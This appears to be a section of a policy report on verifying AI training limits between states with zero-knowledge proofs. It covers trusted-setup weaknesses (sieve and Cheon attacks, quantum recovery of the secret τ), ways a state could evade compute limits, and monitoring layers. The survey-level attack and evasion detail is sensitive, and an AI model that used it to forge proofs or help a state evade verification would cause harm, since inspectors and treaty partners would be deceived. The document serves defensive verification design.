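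The experiment was part of a long negotiation. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine recount that the two countries spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating how to verify two treaties they had observed since 1977. A 40-day ceremony would be a small part of a negotiation that long. Van der Vink and Paine also argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with a ceremony, because nobody can prove that the other side's secret is gone. A government that contributed would have a good answer, but it would have to explain to its legislature why the other side's secret doesn't matter. A transparent proof system would avoid the need for this explanation because it involves no such secret.

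## Could a state recover the secret from the published parameters?

Even if every participant deletes their secret, the published points [1] and [τ] determine τ. Anyone who could calculate τ from these points could forge proofs. With the best published methods, ordinary computers would need at least centuries to calculate τ. A large quantum computer could do it in about an hour, and a state that built one might not disclose it.

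### What keeps τ hidden?

The security proofs for KZG, Groth16 and their ceremonies use several assumptions about what nobody can feasibly do.

| Assumption | What nobody can feasibly do | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | Calculate τ from [1] and [τ] | Finding the trapdoor from two points |
| q-strong Diffie–Hellman | Find a number c and the point [1/(τ + c)], given the powers of τ up to the q-th | Finding the trapdoor from the whole list, or forging KZG openings |
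| Knowledge assumption | Produce a valid [1], [τ] and [τ²] without knowing τ | Well-formed parameters that leak a prover's data |
| Algebraic group model | Produce a new point except by combining points already seen | Forgeries that use some other way of making points |

Wang and colleagues note that nobody can extract τ from the list as long as the q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. That assumption could fail even if τ stayed hidden, because somebody might find a way to calculate [1/(τ + c)] without knowing τ. But the only known attacks on pairing-based cryptography try to solve the discrete logarithm problem directly, according to *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, a draft guide to choosing curves (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2026). A state's chances of recovering τ therefore depend mainly on how hard it is to compute discrete logarithms on the chosen curve.

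### How much work would ordinary computers need?

On the curve itself, the best general method takes about as many steps as the square root of the group's size, or about 2¹²⁷ for BN254, the curve used in Perpetual Powers of Tau.

An attacker can use the pairing to turn [1] and [τ] into two elements of a finite field, g and g to the power τ. For BN254, these elements are about 3,000 bits long, but finding τ from them is easier than finding it on the curve because the attacker can use the number field sieve. The sieve collects a huge number of relations between small elements, then solves them as a system of linear equations. Nobody knows a similar method for the points of a well-chosen curve.

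Many programmers adopted BN254 believing that an attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, which cryptographers call 128-bit security. In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu published a faster version of the sieve. Sakemi and colleagues now put BN254 at no more than 100 bits, and *Praxis* (2026), a paper on a different use of the same curve, cites an estimate of 2¹⁰³ operations. *Praxis* also notes that the generic group model, which treats points as meaningless labels, does not capture this attack. A security proof in that model can therefore make the curve look stronger than it is.

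An attack on BN254 would still take an enormous amount of computation. A billion processors, each performing 10¹² operations per second, would need about 320 years to complete 2¹⁰³ operations.

Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an audit report, says Zcash switched to the curve BLS12-381 because of the improved sieve. Ethereum's KZG ceremony also used BLS12-381. Sakemi and colleagues estimate the curve's security at about 126 bits, while *Finesse* (2025), a design framework for pairing hardware, puts it at 123. At 126 bits, the same billion processors would need 2.7 billion years.

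These estimates can still fall. *High-Order Galois Automorphisms for TNFS Linear Algebra* (Al Aswad, Pierrot and Thomé, 2026) makes the sieve's linear algebra about 144 times faster for the type of field that BN254 and BLS12-381 use, and tests the method on small examples. The total work falls by less than a factor of 144, or about 7 bits, because collecting the relations takes as long as before.

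### Why do longer lists weaken the secret?

The published list contains more than [τ], and the extra powers help an attacker. The post *Cheon's attack and its effect on the security of big trusted setups* explains that τ becomes easier to find if the attacker also has [τᵈ], where d divides one less than the size of the group.

In the small example, where arithmetic wraps around at 101 and τ = 16, an attacker who has only [τ] must try up to 100 values. If the list also includes [τ¹⁰], which is [36], the attacker needs at most 20 tries. Only ten non-zero numbers modulo 101 are tenth powers, so the attacker can identify 36 in at most ten tries. Ten numbers, including 16, have 36 as their tenth power, and comparing each of them with [τ] takes at most ten more tries.

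In a real group, faster search methods reduce both stages to their square roots, so for a group of size p the attack takes roughly

√(p/d) + √d

steps. Each doubling of d saves the attacker half a bit. Large values of d are available because designers deliberately choose groups whose size minus 1 is divisible by a high power of two, which speeds up the prover's work with polynomials.

The post estimates that recovering the secret from the published powers would take about 2¹¹⁴ steps for both Perpetual Powers of Tau and Filecoin's parameters. On BN254, the sieve takes less computation than this. Filecoin uses BLS12-381, where the long list of powers removes part of the curve's security advantage, although each step takes up to a few hundred point additions. States should therefore not publish more powers than their circuits need. Shortening a list from 2²⁸ to 2²⁴ powers would regain about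 two bits of security.

### One quantum computation, unlimited forgeries

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, lets a quantum computer find discrete logarithms efficiently. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, describes an "on-setup" attack, in which the attacker runs the algorithm once on a trusted setup's public parameters and obtains τ. The attacker can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer, and the forgeries work until people stop using those parameters.

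The recovered secret is a 32-byte number that its owner can copy, share with an ally or sell. A state without a quantum computer could steal it from a state that has one.

A single run could also break many Groth16 circuits, because anyone who knows α can forge proofs for every circuit built on the same first phase. The 16 projects that start from the same contribution to Perpetual Powers of Tau have added only public beacon numbers to it, so all 16 would be open to forgery.

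Avoiding a ceremony doesn't always prevent the attack. A quantum computer could calculate the hidden numbers that link the points in Hyrax-style commitments, which zkLLM and VeriLoRA use. A prover could then swap one set of weights for another. Babbush and colleagues therefore classify several systems without a trusted setup as vulnerable to on-setup attacks.

### How large a quantum computer?

Babbush and colleagues give detailed estimates only for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. It has no efficient pairing, so it can't serve for KZG or Groth16. They need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit made from many error-prone physical ones. They calculate that fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits would be enough and that the algorithm would take 18 to 23 minutes.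 (Their often-quoted figure of nine minutes applies to a machine that has already completed half of the calculation before it learns its target.)

The estimates no longer depend on Google's zero-knowledge proof, whose software Trail of Bits fooled. Google withheld its circuits, but two months after it published the proof, Schrottenloher (2026) openly published circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. These use about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's.

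Schrottenloher also gives a version for any prime of the same size, which covers BN254. BLS12-381 has longer, 381-bit coordinates, but its group size is about 2²⁵⁵, so the algorithm needs no more point additions. Each addition requires about 50% more qubits and a little over twice as many gates.

| Curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes | Babbush and colleagues |
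| BN254 | 1,210 | 106 million | 27 minutes | Schrottenloher's circuit for any prime |
| BLS12-381 | about 1,750 | about 230 million | about 1 hour | The same circuit, scaled up |

The times for BN254 and BLS12-381 assume 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, as Google does. The last row is a rough extrapolation, but it agrees with Babbush and colleagues, who expect that the first machines able to break secp256k1 will also be able to break BLS12-381, or will need to be only somewhat larger to do so.

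Other types of hardware might need far fewer physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) proposes a machine made of neutral atoms. Such machines run a hundred to a thousand times slower than superconducting ones, according to Babbush and colleagues. Their slowness makes it hard to steal a bitcoin payment in transit, but it matters little for proof parameters, which stay the same for years.

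*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking secp256k1 would take about 30,000 qubits and one hour. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that bit flips practically never happen, a far lower rate than anyone has measured. If they happened about once an hour, the team's estimate for a related problem, factoring a 2,048-bit number, would rise from 23,000 to 45,000 qubits.

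### How close is such a machine?

Public demonstrations of quantum attacks on elliptic-curve keys are still tiny. The largest so far, which won a prize from the company Project Eleven in April 2026, broke a 15-bit key. A key of that size has only 32,768 possible values, so a laptop can find it immediately by trying them all.

We can infer little from this about how much time is left. Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers overcome particular obstacles to building larger machines. A team might overcome all of them before it attacks even a 32-bit key, and then reach 256 bits soon afterwards. Gidney, who designed the circuits that Google withheld, puts the chance of a code-breaking machine "within years" at more than 10% but not more than 50% (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026).

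The algorithms also keep improving. Gidney had not expected the withheld circuits to stay secret for a year, partly because Google's earlier papers contained the main ideas. Coinlive reports a company founder's claim that two students with AI agents took a weekend to reproduce about 80% of Google's improvement. Even if that claim is exaggerated, a government with good cryptographers can probably find such circuits without help, though it would still have to build the machine, which remains the difficult part.

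### What if a state succeeds in secret?

Babbush and colleagues expect quantum computing programmes to become less open as they approach this capability, and suggest that the first sign of a working machine may be thefts on a blockchain. A government that wanted to deceive inspectors would have no reason to steal coins and would gain more by keeping the machine secret, since rivals would stop using the parameters as soon as they learned of it.

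In a joint ceremony, State A can rely on its own secret because B would have to steal it to learn τ. With a quantum computer, B could instead calculate τ from the public list, no matter how carefully A handled its secret or how many others contributed.

Keeping the parameters among the states would help little, because B needs a copy to make proofs. If B had no quantum computer when the treaty began, it could still use that copy to recover the secret years later, as soon as it had a quantum computer.

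### Which old proofs would still count?

Suppose B recovers τ in 2033. A proof that A received in 2029 remains good evidence, because nobody could have forged it at the time. But A can no longer rely on a proof without a reliable date, since B could have forged it after recovering τ.

A can rely on its own records, but to convince a third state, it could publish a hash of each proof on receipt, for instance in the Bitcoin blockchain, as Zcash did with its first ceremony. The date should not depend only on an elliptic-curve signature, because a quantum computer could forge that too. Bitcoin mining relies on hashing, and Babbush and colleagues see no practical quantum attack on mining for decades.

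A date on a KZG commitment doesn't give the same protection, because in 2034 B could use τ to open a 2029 commitment to any values. Both the commitment and the proof must therefore date from before the break. A hash of the weights stays reliable, so a new proof made with a secure system can still refer to it.

| What A holds | Reliable after B recovers τ? |
|---|---|
| A proof dated before the break | Yes |
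| A proof with no reliable date | No |
| A KZG commitment from before the break, with a proof from after it | No |
| A hash commitment from before the break, with a new hash-based proof | Yes |

A may not know when the break happened. If a quantum computer becomes public in 2033, A has to consider whether B already had one in 2031 or 2029. A would then doubt earlier proofs that were in fact sound.

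The private data in old proofs is much safer. Honest Groth16 proofs look exactly like simulated ones, so even a quantum computer can't extract the weights from them. Hyrax-style commitments also hide their contents if the prover mixes in random numbers. A state that publishes proofs today risks being deceived by later proofs, but its rivals can't use a future quantum computer to recover its weights from the old ones. Encrypted messages often lack this protection, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer if the two sides agreed on their key using elliptic curves.

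### Larger curves, expiry dates or hashes

**Larger curves** are a good defence against ordinary computers. *Finesse* puts the BLS24-509 curve at 192 bits of security, and Sakemi and colleagues recommend BLS48-581 for 256-bit security. Larger curves add little protection against quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues estimate that attacking a 1,024-bit curve would require almost 5,000 logical qubits and take 64 times as long. The attack would take about a day instead of 23 minutes, which is no obstacle if the parameters stay in use for years.

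States would also have to agree on the curve, which even specialists argue about. In *Re: Pairing-Friendly Curves*, Aranha (2026) objected in May that one of the curves in the draft guide sacrificed up to 20% of its speed for about three extra bits of security. Aranha had earlier complained that the selection relied on an international standard that cost 185 Swiss francs to read, and Sakemi replied that the standard was only supporting evidence. Rival states would have a further reason to insist on a public justification for the choice, because a state that proposes the constants might know of a hidden weakness in them, as many people suspect the NSA did with Dual EC.

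**Expiry dates** limit the time an attacker has to find each τ. The post about Cheon's attack suggests estimating how long it would take to find τ and updating the parameters before then. This works against Cheon's method, because an attacker has to start again each time the parameters change. It offers less protection against the number field sieve, because the stages that take the most computation depend only on the field. An attacker who had completed them could find each later τ with little extra computation. Even daily updates would be too slow against a quantum computer that needs an hour to find τ, which could finish before some proofs about AI models were complete.

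A useful expiry date would therefore apply to the whole proof system, not just to one set of parameters. The states should fix the date in advance rather than wait for evidence of a working quantum computer, because they would then depend on an announcement from the state that built it, which would have the strongest reason to keep it secret.

**Hash-based proofs** contain no hidden number for Shor's algorithm to find. Their security depends on the assumptions described earlier about the hash function and the tables that provers commit to. Grover's algorithm lets quantum computers search for a hash function's input faster, but Babbush and colleagues argue that the extra computation needed to correct errors cancels almost all of the speedup. Ethereum's researchers are looking at hash-based replacements for KZG commitments, even though these would require more data.

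An agreement on AI might last for decades, and its members can handle proofs of a few hundred kilobytes, so hash-based proofs are the better choice from the start. If the states still want to use Groth16 to compress STARKs, each verifier should also receive and store the original STARK. If Groth16 were later broken, the verifier could check the stored STARKs without asking anyone to prove old claims again.

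## What would a valid proof of training leave unverified?

Suppose state B sends state A a proof that "this run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations", as their agreement requires. Assume nobody can forge such proofs and A's verifier has no bugs. B may still have broken the agreement, because the proof covers only the run that B declared and relies on a program's definition of an operation.

A US executive order used a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. Peigné and colleagues point out that both rules relied on developers to report their own totals. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a limit of 10²⁶ would allow a run about 2.6 times as large.

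### What counts as an operation?

Suppose B trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The total is about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit.

But trainers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. B has therefore complied if the treaty counts only the operations the training method requires, but not if it counts every operation the chips performed. Baker and colleagues note that one common measure of how well a run uses its chips counts only unique operations. The treaty also has to specify whether an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit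 one, and whether "this run" includes failed attempts, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

Somebody then has to write these decisions into the program that the proof is about. For this limit, the running total in Peigné and colleagues' design works as follows:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t ≤ 10²⁶.

If B's run has a million equal steps, each adds 9 × 10¹⁹ to the total. The program calculates this number from B's private description of the model and does not measure what the chips did. A must therefore trust the program to count every kind of operation the description can contain. The program should stop at an unfamiliar operation, because counting it as zero would let B prove a total that was too low. Trail of Bits did something similar when it got Google's simulator to carry out Toffoli gates without counting them.

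The program is public, so each state can have its own experts read it, compile it and compare its totals with hand calculations for small models. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program matches a specification, can rule out many programming errors, but it can't show that the specification matches the treaty. Lawyers and engineers have to decide together whether it does, and again whenever developers invent a model design that the program can't describe. The states therefore need a procedure for approving new versions of the program. Without one, a change to the program could loosen the limit without an amendment to the treaty.

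Even if the program works perfectly, the rule it enforces may be poorly chosen. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations may not serve its real aim, such as preventing dangerous capabilities, and that more efficient algorithms will make violations easier over time. *Summary*, a 2026 overview of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capabilities. Naci Cankaya, also of MIRI, goes further in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, arguing that knowing a model's total operations is not enough to expose covert development. Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, so that inspectors can also check rules about what people use a model for.

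### What connects the proof to real chips?

B's own machines produce the hashes that B publishes, so A relies on the network taps in Peigné and colleagues' design to show that the chips did the work.

The operation count is also only as reliable as the taps. If B trained a larger model than it declared, the weights would not fit the published hashes. But if B trained for more steps than it declared, the hashes for the declared steps could still be consistent. A would notice the extra steps because the taps had recorded more exchanges between computers than the declared run needed.

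Peigné and colleagues describe two kinds of tap. The stronger is the auditor's own device, attached to the cables. The other uses programmable network cards that sign their own records, so A would have to trust the cards' manufacturer and software. Both record only traffic between servers, so they miss traffic on the fast links between chips inside a server. Both also require an agreed way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the calculation, and no stable public standard for this exists yet. The security analysis does not cover compromised taps or taps that the trainer secretly controls.

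A also has to know where the starting weights came from. If B took them from an earlier training run, the running total leaves out all the earlier work. The treaty could require B either to generate the starting weights from a public random number, using a method the program can repeat, or to link them to a proof of the earlier run. Peigné and colleagues leave this problem to a later version of their design.

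Accidental hardware errors complicate the checks further. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours according to the studies Peigné and colleagues cite. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, B's run takes about 62 million GPU-hours and would contain roughly 600 to 6,000 such errors. When a check fails, A can't immediately tell whether the cause is an error or a violation. Cankaya warns that cheaters could pass off violations as malfunctions, but also that treating every malfunction as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that A first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown.

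### What if B uses other computers?

To cover undeclared work as well, Baker and colleagues adapt the International Atomic Energy Agency's framework and divide verification into four tasks. For the limit of 10²⁶ operations, the tasks are as follows.

| What A needs to establish | Does B's proof help? | What else A needs |
|---|---|---|
| B described its declared run accurately | Yes, for the parts that B proves | Taps or other records of real activity |
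| The declared run stayed under the limit | Yes | A program that matches the treaty |
| B did no other large-scale work in its known data centres | No | Logs, taps and power measurements |
| B has no hidden data centres large enough to matter | No | Chip inventories, inspections and intelligence |

If B wants to cheat, it will choose the task at which A is weakest. If A has a 99% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its real chance of catching B is about 50%. B might also combine a small violation in a known data centre with another in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this with stricter thresholds for each task, for example half the overall limit.

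At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. Those chips are only 1.5 to 2% of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, so a chip inventory would have to be quite accurate.

Inspectors can check an inventory by sampling. Suppose B's inventory lists 1.5 million chips, of which 30,000 are not where B says they are. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But sampling the inventory can't reveal chips that were never listed. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and acknowledge that chips already in use would be a challenge.

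### Several runs, one model

B could also stay under the limit by splitting the training into several declared runs. Suppose the first run uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second run starts from the resulting weights and uses another 3 × 10²⁵. Both proofs are valid, although the final model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

The treaty can prevent this by applying the limit to a model's whole training history. The second run's total would then start at 9 × 10²⁵, and the program would check that the run's starting weights have the same hash as the first run's final weights. The rule is harder to write if a developer merges several models or trains one model on another's outputs. In those cases, the states would have to decide how much of the earlier training should count, because comparing hashes can't determine that.

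A developer can also split a single run across several sites. MIRI's *Summary* warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to distribute training among many smaller ones. It recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because only a few suppliers can make advanced chips. Peigné and colleagues add that distributed runs are harder to monitor with network taps, because different organisations may control different parts of the network.

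### Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models

Peigné and colleagues' design covers only dense pre-training so far. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. A program that counted all the parameters for every token would overstate the number of operations about thirtyfold.

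Correcting the count is easy if every token uses the same number of experts. Proving that the training followed the declared procedure is harder, because each token's path depends on the data. The trainer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step. The proof would then have to show that the router chose the highest-scoring experts and followed a declared rule for breaking ties.

In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces answers, receives scores for them and learns from the results. Much of the training data therefore doesn't exist when B makes its first commitment. B would have to prove that the right version of the model produced the answers from declared random seeds, and that the scores followed a declared rule. If another model gives the scores, B would also have to prove how it trained that model. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and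 programming tasks, where a fixed test can score the answers. The treaty must also specify whether producing the answers counts as training under the limit on operations.

Peigné and colleagues begin with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model builds on its pre-training. They also say that pre-training remains the largest block of training compute. But they acknowledge that advanced capabilities increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts designs, so an agreement that relied on their current proof design would leave unverified much of what makes leading models capable.

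### Six layers of evidence

Each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose could in principle help with all four tasks.

| Layer | What it could show about B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Rivals may not trust the chips, and attackers have broken similar features |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared run | Complete coverage requires redesigned hardware |
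| Physical sensors | Whether power use and similar signals fit the declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden runs or data centres | B may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared activity, even without B's cooperation | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

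The chip layer gives the most direct view of the calculation, but it may be the hardest to secure. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Sensors are easier to add to existing data centres, but they can't measure operations directly. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the work and the software. A would have to estimate how efficiently B's declared run should have used the chips, and the uncertainty in that estimate could hide a smaller, undeclared run.

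The layers that rely on people need less new technology, so states could introduce them sooner. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect witnesses to provide less protection if AI systems take over more of the development work.

The six layers support one another because a state that wants to defeat the technical checks may need engineers to tamper with chips or taps, and any of those engineers could report it. But Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers will be possible to circumvent until researchers solve a long list of problems.

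### Repeating samples instead of proving them

A could also check B's declared run by repeating random parts of it. The trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart describe would report only whether the results matched. They warn that the information involved might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, so even a small leak could be unacceptable.

Cankaya's system avoids the need for a data centre or chip that both states trust.

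1. Taps in B's data centre record the network traffic and send A only hashes of it. B stores the traffic itself.
2. A later selects some of the hashes at random, and B enters the matching data into an isolated auditing environment.
3. Computers supplied by each side repeat the calculation separately and compare their results.
4. The auditing environment releases only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the work complied with the rules.

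Each state relies on its own computers, as it would in a ceremony, but here A's computers handle B's secret data. B therefore receives a copy of everything A's computers send out and can recalculate it to check that no secrets are leaving. Both sides can inspect the simple optical parts that copy signals or make them travel in only one direction. Guards and sensors are still needed to stop anyone from rewiring the equipment or sending data out by radio.

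The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, A can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. Cankaya argues that even a small chance of detection can deter a state if the consequences of being caught are severe enough. But the system monitors only data centres that A knows about, so it depends on a reliable chip inventory.

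*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding way to record a training run. After each update, the software multiplies the model's weights by fixed matrices and publishes a hash of the much smaller result. A change to the weights that leaves this hash the same has to affect many weights at once, so repeating the update is more likely to reveal it. The software also records hashes of the data and of the optimiser's internal state, and repeats a random 1% of the updates. If a trainer falsified 100 updates, these repetitions alone would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 500 false updates, the chance would be 99.3%.

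Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They designed it to help researchers trust one another's published results, not to enforce treaties. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own computer. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, but a government could assign a large team to reverse-engineer the program. Their formal analysis instead assumes a secure method such as a zkVM, which would bring back much of the overhead of cryptographic proof. The verifier must also know the complete starting state, so the method doesn't rule out hidden earlier training.

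### Is the cryptographic part worth having?

Peigné and colleagues argue that, for the checking process, a proof requires the auditor to trust only one public program, the circuits it uses and the mathematics of the proof system. Security chips, by contrast, come from a handful of companies, and new ones designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. A proof also hides the trainer's weights, data and model design from the auditor. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* adds that a developer could answer later audit questions by calculating the answers privately and proving them correct.

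The case against relying on proofs is that the physical connection remains the weak point. Even with a proof, A needs taps to know that the calculation took place, and inspectors to protect the taps. If A has both, rerunning random samples in an isolated room gives similar statistical assurance without waiting for faster proof systems. For this reason, Cankaya makes zero-knowledge proofs the fallback, and notes that reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. A proof of every step would remove the uncertainty from sampling, and Xia and colleagues report that provers can already fold separate step proofs into one certificate for a whole run. But the certificate would cover only the run that the trainer had committed to.

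Proofs could replace the room in which A's computers handle B's data, but not the taps, inventories or inspectors. If A has only a 50% chance of finding a hidden data centre, more certainty about declared runs will do little to deter B from building one. The stronger argument for proofs is that they keep B's weights secret. B might reject the whole agreement if it had to let A's computers handle them, and A would then have no declared runs to check.
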